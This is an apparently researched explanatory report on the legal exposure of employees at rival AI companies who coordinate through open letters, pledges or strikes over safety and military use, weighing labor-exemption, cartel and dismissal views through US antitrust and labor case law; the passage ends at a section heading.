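# Legal exposure of AI company employees who coordinate across rival firms

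## Who coordinates across AI companies, and which laws could apply

Cross-company coordination means that employees of two or more competing AI companies make agreements or act together over their work or their employers' products. It ranges from signing the same open letter to stopping work on the same day. Workers at rival firms have organized together for well over a century, mostly over pay, hours and conditions. The AI cases are unusual because many of these employees want a product restriction, which is a limit on what a company develops or releases, such as a cap on training runs (the long computations in which a model learns from data) or a delayed launch. Others want to keep their employers' models out of certain military uses.

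American law has long had detailed rules for workers who combine to raise wages, and rules against businesses that combine to restrict output. Researchers from rival laboratories who agree to hold back a product on safety grounds somewhat resemble both groups, which complicates their legal position.

Employees coordinate across companies because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a field whose leaders increasingly think they may need to slow down, but in which no lab can do so alone without falling behind. For the employees, this is the reason to act jointly. It also raises antitrust concerns, since antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less.

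### What employees have done so far

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 4 June 2024) asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would stop using agreements that bar criticism about risk, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, support open criticism generally, and not retaliate against people who published risk-related confidential information after other channels had failed. Of the thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two were from Google DeepMind. Only five still worked at the companies in question. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements, most notoriously OpenAI's exit agreements, kept them quiet, while whistleblower law mostly protects reports of illegal conduct and many AI risks break no law. They accepted that companies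 could go on protecting trade secrets. The letter demanded freedom to speak and did not seek limits on any product.

The next large letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", did concern products. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same uses, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. So the signatories wanted two rival companies to take the same position toward a customer. They also wanted staff at each company to know where the others stood, according to the passage quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

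The letter had just over 200 signatures when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) appeared on 27 February, and it grew quickly. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* put the later total at nearly 1,000 people from Google and more than 100 from OpenAI. A separate group of workers made a similar demand of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and also asked them to be open about contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. Google and OpenAI still reached agreements that let the Pentagon use their systems for any lawful purpose, as Lovely recounts.

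In March, Anthropic sued after the Trump administration labeled it a "supply-chain risk". Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, supported the company with an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to the case. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) notes that they signed in a personal capacity. They needed the court's permission to file, as *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported when Judge Rita Lin took the case.

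"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, is by far the largest of these efforts to include staff from across the leading labs. Its signatories ask the US government to back international work on technical and political means of slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary. They do not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) states explicitly in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) gives the full text and a total of 1,224 signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He also reproduces a count by company: 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 4% of the people LinkedIn lists at those three firms.

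The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, so it is not a protest by staff against management. The executives' involvement raises a separate legal question, because an executive can commit a company in a way that a researcher usually cannot. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who also signed, wrote that coordinating a slowdown would be difficult and would raise antitrust issues.

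Reports of a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff followed in November 2026. In practice, a lasting group differs from a letter because its members can later agree on something new.

A web search found no report of a legal claim against anyone for signing one of these letters. This is weak evidence that no signer has faced consequences, because a claim may get no press coverage and a lost promotion would not appear in court records. It would also be odd for OpenAI or Anthropic to sue people over a statement that the company itself endorsed, so the lack of reported claims after "Pacing the Frontier" is little evidence of how a company would respond to a demand it disliked.

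The disputes that turned up are complaints against Google involving its own workers. Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) describes a dismissed engineer's claim that the firing broke whistleblower protections and discriminated on grounds of belief. In an older American case, CBS News reported that federal labor officials accused Google of firing two workers to discourage others from collective activity, an accusation Google denied. Both cases concern organizing or protest inside one company, so neither tests what happens when employees of rival companies act together.

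Many signatories evidently do see a risk. Six of the thirteen people behind the 2024 letter withheld their names. The share was lower for "Pacing the Frontier", where 267 of 1,134 entries were anonymous in a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved on the day of publication.

### Seven forms of coordination

The legal answer depends heavily on what people agree to do. In the example used here, Labs A, B and C compete to build the most capable AI models. Researchers at all three agree not to work on training runs above a stated size until an outside evaluation is in place. They are not asking for money. Their employers have not agreed to anything and may strongly object.

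That agreement is a pledge to refuse certain work, but the same researchers, with the same worry, could coordinate less or more closely. The table lists seven forms of coordination, ordered roughly from talk to joint control over what companies make. The order does not rank legal risk, since a careless private conversation can cause more trouble than a well-run association.

| Form | What the researchers at Labs A, B and C would do | Nearest real case |
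|---|---|---|
| Public letter or petition | Publish a joint request for outside evaluation of large training runs | "Pacing the Frontier"; the court brief for Anthropic |
| Private discussion | Compare their concerns about large runs in a group chat | The preparation of any joint letter |
| Standing association | Set up a group with members and regular meetings | Coalition of Concerned AI Staff |
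| Pledge to refuse certain work | Promise one another not to work on runs above the stated size | None among the letters described above |
| Simultaneous strike or mass resignation | Stop all work, or quit, on the same day if a lab begins such a run | OpenAI staff's threat to quit in 2023, at one company only |
| Pressure on a supplier or customer | Press a cloud provider to stop renting chips to a lab that begins such a run | None among the letters described above |
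| Agreement that executives or companies join | Bring in the labs' chief executives, who adopt the same cap | So far only calls for one |

Nearly everything that employees have done publicly across company lines belongs in the first three rows. The precedents for strikes and resignations come from single companies. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees circulated a letter saying they would quit over the board's removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had offered jobs to all who wanted to leave (Wolfe, 2023, *OpenAI Basically Unionizes*), which made the threat believable. Employees who quit over safety may have no such offer. In the forum discussion *What if AI safety employees unionised*, one participant doubted that many lab employees would give up unvested stock (shares they receive only if they stay). Another objection was that people who resign lose their bargaining power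 with the company. Refusing particular tasks while staying employed avoids both problems. Staff at Google DeepMind in London, who voted in 2026 to join a union, have talked of "research strikes" of this kind.

The last row needs care because asking for an agreement between companies is different from making one. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who later started the lab Thinking Machines, signed "Pacing the Frontier" with a comment that he would like labs to begin designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on all frontier labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). A lawmaker's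 encouragement may help a lab politically, but it does not by itself make an agreement between competitors lawful.

The same conduct can also belong to more than one row. Collecting a thousand signatures from employees of rival companies requires private discussion, and a group chat that begins with shared worries may end with a promise. If researchers at Lab A tell friends at Lab B that they will refuse a task only if Lab B's people refuse too, they have moved from discussion to something close to a pledge, even if nobody writes it down.

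### Liability and lack of protection

People who ask whether such coordination is "legal" are usually asking about both liability and lack of protection. Liability means that a court or agency can hold someone responsible for what they did, through a lawsuit by a company or customer, a government fine, or, at the extreme, criminal charges. Lack of protection means only that the employer may lawfully discipline or fire the employee. Most American employment is "at will", so a company may dismiss someone for any reason that no law or contract rules out, including an act that breaks no law. If a researcher at Lab A refuses an assignment and Lab A lawfully fires her, she owes no damages and has committed no offense, but she loses her salary and perhaps a great deal of unvested stock.

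Only her own employer can fire her, but the government could bring an antitrust claim, and so could a business she has never dealt with that says the agreement injured it. Dismissal is the more familiar and more likely danger. Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, according to Lovely. Workers and employers often dispute whether the employer had the right to dismiss someone, and a worker may need years to win.

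### Which laws apply, and who enforces them

Antitrust law is the most alarming of the laws that could apply. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The Justice Department can enforce it through civil suits or criminal prosecution, and the Federal Trade Commission can challenge the same conduct under its own statute. State attorneys general can also sue, as can private parties injured in their business or property, who can claim three times their losses.

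Defendants can raise the labor exemption as a defense to antitrust claims. The statutory exemption, which comes from the Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, protects workers who act together in their own interest. Much of that protection depends on there being a labor dispute, meaning a controversy over terms of employment or over who represents the workers. Norris-LaGuardia also sharply limits federal courts' power to issue injunctions in such disputes. Judges have added a nonstatutory exemption for certain agreements tied to collective bargaining between unions and employers.

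At most private companies, the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) governs whether an employer can fire employees for coordinating. Its section 7 protects concerted activity, which is group action by employees for "mutual aid or protection", and employers may not punish them for it. This can include ordinary conversation. The Nation (2025), in an article about people who rate AI outputs for the contractor GlobalLogic, explained that an employer who lets staff chat about non-work topics on the job must also let them discuss working conditions. It is less clear whether a model's safety counts as a working condition.

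An employee with a section 7 claim must file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) and cannot go straight to court. The NLRB's general counsel decides whether to bring a case, so politics matters more here than in most of the other areas. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* reported on 5 December 2026 that the Board again had enough members to decide cases, was now under Republican leadership, and might reconsider several precedents.

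The NLRA also restricts secondary boycotts, in which a labor organization pressures a neutral company to stop dealing with the company involved in the dispute. The NLRB can seek a court order against the organization, and a company harmed by the boycott can sue the organization for damages.

Contract and trade secret law govern what employees tell one another. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Usually the employer sues, under a confidentiality agreement or state and federal trade secret statutes, but federal prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for deliberate theft.

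British law covers the same issues through different statutes and enforcers. The main enforcers are the Competition and Markets Authority, for agreements that restrict competition; employment tribunals, for dismissals; and the ordinary courts, for employers' claims over strikes and confidential information.

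## Three views of the legal risk

People disagree about how much legal danger this coordination creates, and most arguments fit one of three views. On the labor view, researchers who jointly refuse work are doing what strikers have always done, and Congress exempted strikes from antitrust law. On the cartel view, an agreement across rival companies to hold back a product harms competition no matter who signs it. On the dismissal view, lawsuits are unlikely, and researchers should worry more about losing their jobs and equity, or facing a claim that they broke confidentiality.

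A proposal from November 2026 offers a concrete case for all three. In *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Abu Baker (2026) suggested that technical staff at all the major AI companies strike for two weeks to a month, ideally joined by government, nonprofit and independent researchers. The strikers would spend the time on policy work and lobbying for progress toward an international framework for a pause, and could strike again if they got none. Abu Baker offered this as an idea for others to criticize, but it goes well beyond the letters. It resembles the pledge at Labs A, B and C in the ways that matter legally: the participants work for competitors, withhold their labor, and want a product restriction.

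### The labor view

The case for the labor view starts with how courts treated workers before Congress intervened. In a January 2025 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cited one count of at least 4,300 injunctions against union activity between 1880 and 1930. It also noted that during the Clayton Act debate, Senator Henry Ashurst complained of "strained and harsh" readings of the Sherman Act. His example was the Danbury Hatters case, in which a hat manufacturer had sued union members over a boycott.

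Congress responded in 1914 by declaring that human labor "is not a commodity or article of commerce". Hafiz (2025), in *Toward a Progressive Labor Antitrust*, argues that lawmakers chose the word "commodity" deliberately. It came from a tradition of reformers and economists who thought that leaving wages to competition did deep harm to society, and that wages were better set by workers who were free to associate, coordinate and strike. If Hafiz is right, the exemption is more than a favor to one group of sellers, because Congress rejected the idea that workers should compete like sellers of goods.

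The Clayton Act also barred federal courts from using antitrust law to stop collective refusals to work, picketing and boycotts. Courts read this narrowly, so Congress passed the Norris-LaGuardia Act. OnLabor's *Labor's Antitrust Immunity for Independent Contractor Workers* recounts that the Supreme Court then recognized an exemption for "labor acting alone", meaning without businesses as partners. The exemption also requires a labor dispute.

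The researchers at Labs A, B and C fit much of this description. They withhold only their own work, no company has joined them, and each lab is still free to find other people for the training run. It is also not unusual for workers at competing firms to act together. The forum post *Unions for AI safety?* points out that unions often negotiate with several companies at once, even in fiercely competitive industries, and suggests that an AI union could organize slowdowns or strikes at several labs at the same time. The post treats this as ordinary union activity and does not discuss antitrust, so it is evidence of how organizers think but not much of a legal argument.

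A defender of the labor view can add that strikes nearly always reduce output. When car workers walk out, their employer makes fewer cars and customers wait. If that were enough to make an agreement unlawful, antitrust law would forbid most strikes, the result Congress was trying to prevent.

Car workers, however, usually stop production to get something else, such as higher pay, whereas these researchers want production itself to stop or slow down. The scholarship gives them limited help with this difficulty. Hafiz focuses on wages and workers' power against their own employers. Paul (2016), in *The Enduring Ambiguities of Antitrust Liability for Worker Collective Action*, defends low-wage workers whom companies classify as independent contractors. These workers presumptively fall outside the exemption, so they lack labor protections but risk antitrust liability if they organize to improve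 their conditions. The FTC's statement also dealt with contractors and gig workers, and the majority that issued it was about to leave office.

Salaried researchers at the labs do not have the contractors' problem, but some of the independent researchers in Abu Baker's strike might, since they may be selling services to clients rather than working for an employer.

How the researchers describe their demand may also matter. Lovely reports that staff at Google DeepMind in London who voted to unionize asked for an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds. That is fairly easy to understand as a term of employment, because it concerns what a worker must do to keep the job, but a cap on everyone's training runs is harder to describe that way. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* similarly said that workers commonly act over dangers to themselves, and much less often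 over something like carbon pollution. An AI catastrophe would presumably harm the researchers, but as members of the public rather than as workers.

### The cartel view

The cartel view is based on the harm to customers. If the chief executives of Labs A, B and C agreed on a cap, customers would wait longer for better models, and the labs would stop competing on something that matters a great deal to buyers. Customers would wait just as long if the researchers' pledge worked, even though employees rather than executives made the agreement.

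Abbott (2026) makes the economic argument in *Cartels With Benefits*. He thinks competition generally serves the public better than private agreements to suppress it, and sees no reason to make an exception for labor. In his view, workers who would otherwise compete but jointly withhold their services are coordinating as sellers, which has the structure of a cartel, and the immunity Congress gave to some of this coordination does not change the economics. He applies the same principle to employers, and wants antitrust enforcers to pursue those who fix wages or agree not to recruit each other's staff.

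Abbott worries mainly about people outside the agreement. When labor becomes more expensive, employers hire fewer workers, buy machines, invest less, raise prices or produce less. He cites Liya Palagashvili and Revana Sharfuddin's review of 147 studies, which found that powerful unions can win short-term gains while contributing to slower job growth and lower spending on research and development. The studies cover unions in general, so they provide little evidence about how a safety pledge would affect AI. But a critic would point out that an ordinary wage demand reduces research investment as an unwanted side effect, while researchers who refuse to work on large training runs would be reducing research on purpose.

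Another objection concerns who gets to decide. Abbott wants legislatures to take responsibility for the tradeoffs that exemptions create, rather than have courts hide them behind an "elastic" definition of a labor dispute. Abu Baker's post would give him a good example. Abu Baker argues that if chief executives and countries cannot coordinate a pause, a few thousand researchers could strike and "mandate it". Many people who fear advanced AI would find this encouraging, but an antitrust lawyer could quote it as evidence that the strikers meant to replace an agreement between companies with one of their own.

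Abbott, however, argues against extending the exemption to independent contractors, among whom he lists rideshare drivers, consultants and data trainers. He is not writing about AI researchers. He accepts the exemption for employees as settled law and considers its repeal unrealistic. As the law stands, his argument does not apply to an employee who strikes for higher pay.

A researcher who strikes for a cap on training runs has more reason to worry. According to Abbott, the existing exemption lets employees, unionized or not, take certain joint action through a genuine labor organization that seeks better wages, hours or working conditions. Researchers in a group chat may have no such organization, and they are not seeking better wages or hours, so they could fall outside the exemption even if nobody narrowed it.

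Distrust of the companies makes the cartel view more appealing. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Amodei had just published an essay urging the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that the companies' antitrust worries were making many people suspect ulterior motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

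These critics are talking about companies, but their suspicion could extend to employees, because executives who wanted a cap but feared antitrust law might gladly let their staff impose one. Felstead argues in Lawfare that a company's antitrust risk from a pause depends on how firmly the labs commit to each other, and that a lab that pauses alone has made no agreement. The researchers cannot use that defense for a pledge, because the purpose of a pledge is to commit to each other.

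The cartel view is weakest where it treats the researchers as if they were the labs. The researchers have no models to sell and compete with one another only for jobs, if at all, while their employers compete for customers as hard as before. It is unclear whether an agreement among researchers restrains trade in AI models, even if it delays a model.

### The dismissal view

Both arguments are about what would happen if somebody brought a case, while the dismissal view is a practical judgment that probably nobody will. No reported lawsuit has followed any of the cross-company letters. A prosecutor who charged a group of researchers would have to persuade a jury to convict people for trying to prevent a catastrophe. A lab that sued its own staff would have to hand over internal documents, quite possibly including some about the danger the staff had complained about.

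Firing someone is much easier, because the employer does not need a judge's permission and can act the same day. If the NLRA does not protect the refusal, a dismissed researcher may have no remedy for the lost job or equity. Some employment lawyers are pessimistic about NLRA protection. Law360's *Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections For Political Protest* reports that experts saw an "uphill battle" for social and political advocacy after an NLRB attorney concluded that Microsoft had lawfully fired organizers of a protest over Gaza.

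Confidentiality claims are another danger that does not depend on antitrust law. To coordinate a refusal, researchers at rival labs have to talk about their work, and their employers may be able to read some of what they write. An employer that wants to punish a strike leader might find it easier to sue over one careless message than to prove the strike illegal. Employees could also suffer losses that never lead to a legal case. The commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* who mentioned carbon pollution also feared that hiring teams would start to screen out people known for wanting to slow the company down.

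Abu Baker admits that strikers would run a personal risk but argues that it would be lower than it looks, because the strike would involve many labs, chief executives already recognize the need to slow down, and the strikers would be acting in good faith.

Numbers probably help protect strikers from dismissal, because a lab cannot easily fire most of its researchers in one week. But most of that protection comes from numbers within each lab. Abu Baker is reassured by the strike's spread across competitors, which is what raises the question under Section 1. The executives' sympathy may make them reluctant to fire anyone, but it may also make outsiders wonder whether the companies were secretly part of the plan. Good faith might influence a manager, but an at-will employer does not have to consider it.

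### What bargaining power can and cannot do

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the dismissal view in November 2026. He argued that scarce researchers have bargaining power whether or not the law protects them. An employer may have every right to fire them and still be unable to do without them.

There is good evidence that these researchers are scarce. Lovely describes researchers at the leading companies as irreplaceable for now, and notes that they can command compensation packages of a billion dollars or more. Employees have also won before. Google did not renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, in 2019 after widespread opposition from its staff. Palantir then took the work, which illustrates why employees want to coordinate across companies.

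Results since then have been less encouraging. Google fired protesters in 2024, and the letters of early 2026 did not prevent the military agreements. One explanation is that a famous researcher has far more bargaining power than a junior engineer whose visa depends on the job. Another is that workers' bargaining power depends on what they demand. Lovely thinks AI workers can influence whether their bosses sign a contract with the Pentagon, but does not expect them to turn the companies away from their main goal of building AI that can replace human labor. Demanding a cap on large training runs comes close to asking the companies to turn away from that goal.

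Researchers' scarcity may not last either. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (August 2026) reported that some researchers think the time in which they can command a premium for their expertise is running out, because AI systems may take over more of their work. Abu Baker thought the next 6 to 12 months might be the last chance for a strike to have any effect.

Even at its strongest, the researcher's bargaining power only works on those who want something from her. Lab A wants her back at work, so it has a reason to forgive her. A software company that planned its business around the delayed model has no such reason, nor does a state attorney general or a federal prosecutor, and Lab A cannot drop a case that one of them brings. The lab could offer to pay her legal costs, but that might make it look like a party to the agreement.

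An antitrust claim could be stronger if the researchers who join the pledge are hard to replace, because their refusal may then delay models across the industry. If the labs can replace them all, the pledge will hardly affect the supply of AI models, and a customer will struggle to show any injury. The pledge would restrict output most if it included the researchers with the most power over their employers, who would also have enough money to be worth suing.

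This is a gap in Alexander's argument, but it does not show that outsiders are likely to sue. A business that sued would have to prove what it lost because a model arrived late, and the law is unclear on whether it could win. Alexander's argument is good as far as the employer is concerned, but it is much less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the pledge is lawful.

### Five questions that divide the views

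The views part on five questions, and a researcher could do well on one and badly on the next.

1. Is the refusal a restraint of trade? The cartel view depends on a yes. If researchers who withhold their own labor do not restrain trade in their employers' products, there is no antitrust violation and they do not need an exemption.

2. Does the labor exemption cover it? This matters only if the refusal might otherwise be illegal. The researchers at Labs A, B and C are acting without any company, which helps them, but they may not have a labor dispute if their real disagreement is about the product.

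3. Is it protected against dismissal? Even a complete victory on antitrust would not save anyone's job. That depends mainly on whether section 7 of the NLRA covers a demand about the safety of a model.

4. Is any of it secondary? The researchers might ask a cloud provider to stop renting chips to Lab B, although they have no quarrel with the provider. The rules on secondary boycotts apply to labor organizations, which creates an awkward choice: the more the group resembles a union, the better its claim to the labor exemption, and the more likely it is that these rules apply to it.

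5. What information may pass between the researchers? A pledge about runs above a stated size is hard to keep unless people know when such a run is planned, and a lab may well treat that as a trade secret. The messages could also help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement.

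## Whether antitrust law reaches employees who refuse work together

Even without the labor exemption, the researchers' pledge may not break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between separate actors that unreasonably restrain trade across state lines or with foreign countries. Companies sell AI models nationwide, so a plaintiff could easily meet the interstate requirement. The plaintiff would have more trouble proving an agreement and showing that employees who refuse work restrain a market in which they sell nothing.

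### An agreement between separate actors

A Section 1 case requires an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, which treats the agreement itself as the offense, so prosecutors need not show that anyone acted on it. In principle, a signed pledge to refuse work on training runs above a stated size could be enough even if no lab ever began one. A private plaintiff would still have to show an injury.

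Courts treat a company and its staff as one actor when the staff are doing the company's business. If Lab A's research team decides in a meeting to delay a model, that is Lab A's decision, and there is no second party to agree with. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary in *Copperweld* (1984).

Researchers who defy Lab A fit this rule badly because they act for themselves and against their employer. A lawyer could call them separate sellers of labor even though they work for the same firm. An ordinary walkout at one firm avoids antitrust trouble mainly because of the law on strikes. Still, if only Lab A's researchers refuse, Labs B and C can continue the work and take Lab A's customers. Once researchers at all three labs join, nobody can argue that a single firm acted alone, and there may be no rival left to do the work.

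Similar conduct alone is not an agreement, so researchers at three labs could read the same alarming evaluation and each independently refuse work without forming one. But it doesn't take much to turn such refusals into an agreement. In *State of Missouri v. National Organization for Women Inc* (1980), a political boycott case, the Eighth Circuit summarized the trial judge's view of what would prove a conspiracy if the Sherman Act applied: an invitation to act, a strong motive for acting together, and knowledge that others were doing the same. An open letter that asked researchers everywhere to refuse large runs, followed by a wave of refusals, would come close to this. "Pacing the Frontier" does not, because its signatories agreed on what to ask of the government and made no promises about their own work.

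### Which market the refusal might restrain

A plaintiff could look for a restraint in the labor market, where researchers sell their work to labs, or in the market for AI models, where labs sell to customers.

Researchers who might compete for the same jobs do not illegally restrain trade in the labor market merely by agreeing not to do part of the work. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Apex Hosiery Co. v. Leader* (1940), Justice Harlan Stone wrote that employees who combine necessarily reduce competition among themselves, but that the common law did not treat this as an illegal restraint of trade when Congress passed the Sherman Act. He thought the Clayton Act's declaration about human labor made this clear. Because he relied partly on that declaration, this reasoning overlaps with the labor exemption, but he used the declaration to explain what "restraint of trade" itself means.

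*Apex* matters even more for the product market. Members of a hosiery workers' union, only a few of whom worked for the owner, seized the factory in a sit-down strike to make the owner accept the union. They damaged much of the machinery and repeatedly refused to let the owner remove 130,000 dozen pairs of finished hose, worth $800,000 and mostly bound for other states. The owner sued under the Sherman Act and won triple damages at trial.

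The Supreme Court found no violation. It accepted that the strikers had meant to stop the shipments, in the sense that people intend the natural results of what they do. But they wanted the owner to give in, and there was no evidence that they were trying to affect hosiery prices or competition between hosiery makers. Their violence may well have made them liable under state law, but it did not turn the strike into a restraint of trade.

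This is the researchers' most helpful precedent outside the labor exemption, but Stone's reasoning depends on the strikers' aims. He distinguished several cases that unions had lost, including the one over the Danbury hatters' boycott, because the unions' activities in those cases were "directed at control of the market" and widespread enough to affect it substantially.

Two Supreme Court rulings about one Arkansas coal mine show how much workers' aims can matter. Union members had shut the mine by force, including murder and arson. In 1922 the Court held that they had not violated the Sherman Act, because stopping production obstructed trade in coal only indirectly. In 1925 the Court considered new evidence that union leaders had wanted to keep cheap nonunion coal from reaching other states and undercutting unionized mines, and it held that a jury could find a violation.

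A plaintiff could easily show what the researchers at Labs A, B and C wanted, because they would have written it down. The hosiery strikers would have been happy to see the factory running again under a union contract, whereas the researchers don't want any lab to start the training run until an outside evaluation is in place. If the intent to limit supply made the difference in the 1925 case, the pledge would be the plaintiff's best evidence.

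The researchers have a good reply, which is that a pledge covering every lab equally favors none of them. In the second coal case and the hatters' case, the unions were trying to suppress competition from nonunion producers, which favored the producers that employed their members. Under the pledge, the labs would still compete on price, service and whatever they could build below the stated size. Under *Apex*, a restraint must affect market prices or otherwise deprive buyers of the advantages of free competition. A customer would argue that better models are one of those advantages. The researchers could answer that the customer has lost a product but the sellers are competing as hard as before.

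That reply works only if the pledge applies equally to every lab. If Lab A is ahead and researchers at Labs B and C organize a refusal that applies only to Lab A, their own employers would gain business, and the refusal would start to resemble the old boycotts. A pledge at all three labs avoids this objection but raises another, because it limits supply across the whole industry.

There is also some doubt about how far *Apex* extends beyond unions. The Eighth Circuit recounts that in *Klor's* (1959), a dispute between stores, the Supreme Court criticized a lower court for relying on *Apex* to require proof of a significant effect on the market. The justices noted that the defendant in *Apex* was a union and that the Sherman Act is aimed mainly at combinations with commercial objectives. A researchers' group chat may not count as a union, so a court might not require that proof in a case against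 its members, although their objective is not commercial, which favors requiring it.

### How closely a court would look, and why safety is a poor defense

If a court did find a restraint, it would judge it in one of two ways. Some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, are per se illegal, meaning the court condemns them without asking about their purpose or effects. Most others come under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff usually has to define a market and show that the defendants have power in it. The defendants can then argue that their agreement makes the market work better, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

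Courts normally apply the per se rule to agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites the Supreme Court's explanation that such agreements are so likely to harm competition that a detailed inquiry is not worthwhile. He is writing about labs, though, and the researchers do not compete with one another to sell models. He also notes in the 2025 paper that courts sometimes decline to use the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. A cap that employees impose on unwilling employers is very unfamiliar, so courts are more likely to apply the rule of reason, at least if the researchers demand no money.

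Antitrust law would not let employees defend a joint refusal to work with the argument they care about most, that the refusal protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an engineering society whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. Members could not discuss prices with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to inferior work and endanger the public, and the Court rejected that defense.

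The trial court made no findings on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that none were needed. It called the society's defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, defendants may argue that their agreement promotes competition, but not that competition itself is harmful.

Researchers who fear a race between labs make much the same argument as the engineers. A judge could agree with them about the race and still have to reject their argument as a defense.

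Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by an evaluation, because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer, and the Court specifically refused to make an exception for large projects that affect public safety.

A better argument might start from a point the Court left open. The Court said that ethical norms can sometimes regulate and promote competition, and that such norms belong under the rule of reason. The researchers could argue that an outside evaluation shows customers which models they can trust, so that labs compete on safety as well as capability. This argument fits a pledge that ends once the evaluation is in place, but not a permanent cap. It would also sound contrived if the researchers' own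 messages were only about catastrophe and never about customers.

### The lawyers who stopped taking cases

The Supreme Court's 1990 decision in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* should worry researchers most. It concerned about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who earned most or all of their income by defending people too poor to pay. Since 1970, the city had paid them $30 an hour for work in court and $20 for work outside it. A bill to raise the rate to $50 died in committee in 1982 without a hearing, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association v. Federal Trade Commission*. The chairman of the city council introduced a bill for $35 in March 1983, but the council had not passed it by August.

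The Federal Trade Commission (1988) described what came next in its brief to the Supreme Court. The brief is one side's argument, but the basic events were not in dispute. In August the lawyers agreed to take no new cases without a substantial raise, and posted the signed agreement in the courthouse lounge. They stopped taking new cases on 6 September. Nine days later the public defenders' office could not keep up with the new cases, and its leaders thought the system was about to collapse. The council passed the $35 bill unanimously on 20 September, and the lawyers began taking cases again the next day. The bill was expected to cost the city $4 to $5 million a year.

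The FTC brought a complaint against the lawyers' association and several of its leaders. An administrative law judge dismissed it because he thought city officials had favored a raise anyway and "there was no harm done". The commissioners unanimously reversed him. The appeals court agreed that the boycott was price-fixing, but thought the FTC should have to prove that the lawyers had market power, because the boycott was also a form of expression. The Supreme Court disagreed and held the boycott per se illegal. Enos and Huber (2009) explain in *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990)* that the First Amendment did not protect lawyers who broke the antitrust laws for monetary gain.

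The lawyers had said that better pay would improve representation for the poor. The Court was willing to assume that their motives were altruistic, but held that this did not matter because their immediate objective was a higher price for their own services.

The association later asked for permission to stop work if the city's courts suspended payments again, as they had twice before. It wanted its members to receive the agreed rate on time. The Federal Trade Commission (2002) refused because it considered the timing of a payment part of the price. It relied on a Supreme Court case about beer wholesalers who had agreed to stop giving retailers credit.

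Unlike these lawyers, who were in private practice, the researchers at Labs A, B and C are employees, so they can at least try to claim the labor exemption. The Court also used the per se rule because the lawyers had fixed a price, which the researchers' pledge does not do because it includes no demand for pay.

The organizers could easily lose this advantage if they demand money. They might reasonably want the labs to keep paying people who refuse, or to compensate them for stock that loses value during a delay. The FTC could then argue that researchers at rival firms had made a joint demand about the price of their work. But pay is also the classic subject of a labor dispute, so the same demand could help the researchers claim the exemption.

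The lawyers' case also shows that a small group can have a great deal of market power. About 1,200 lawyers had registered for the program, but the administrative law judge found that no one could replace the 100 or so regulars. A plaintiff could make a similar argument about the scarce researchers at the leading labs.

### Boycotts with a political aim

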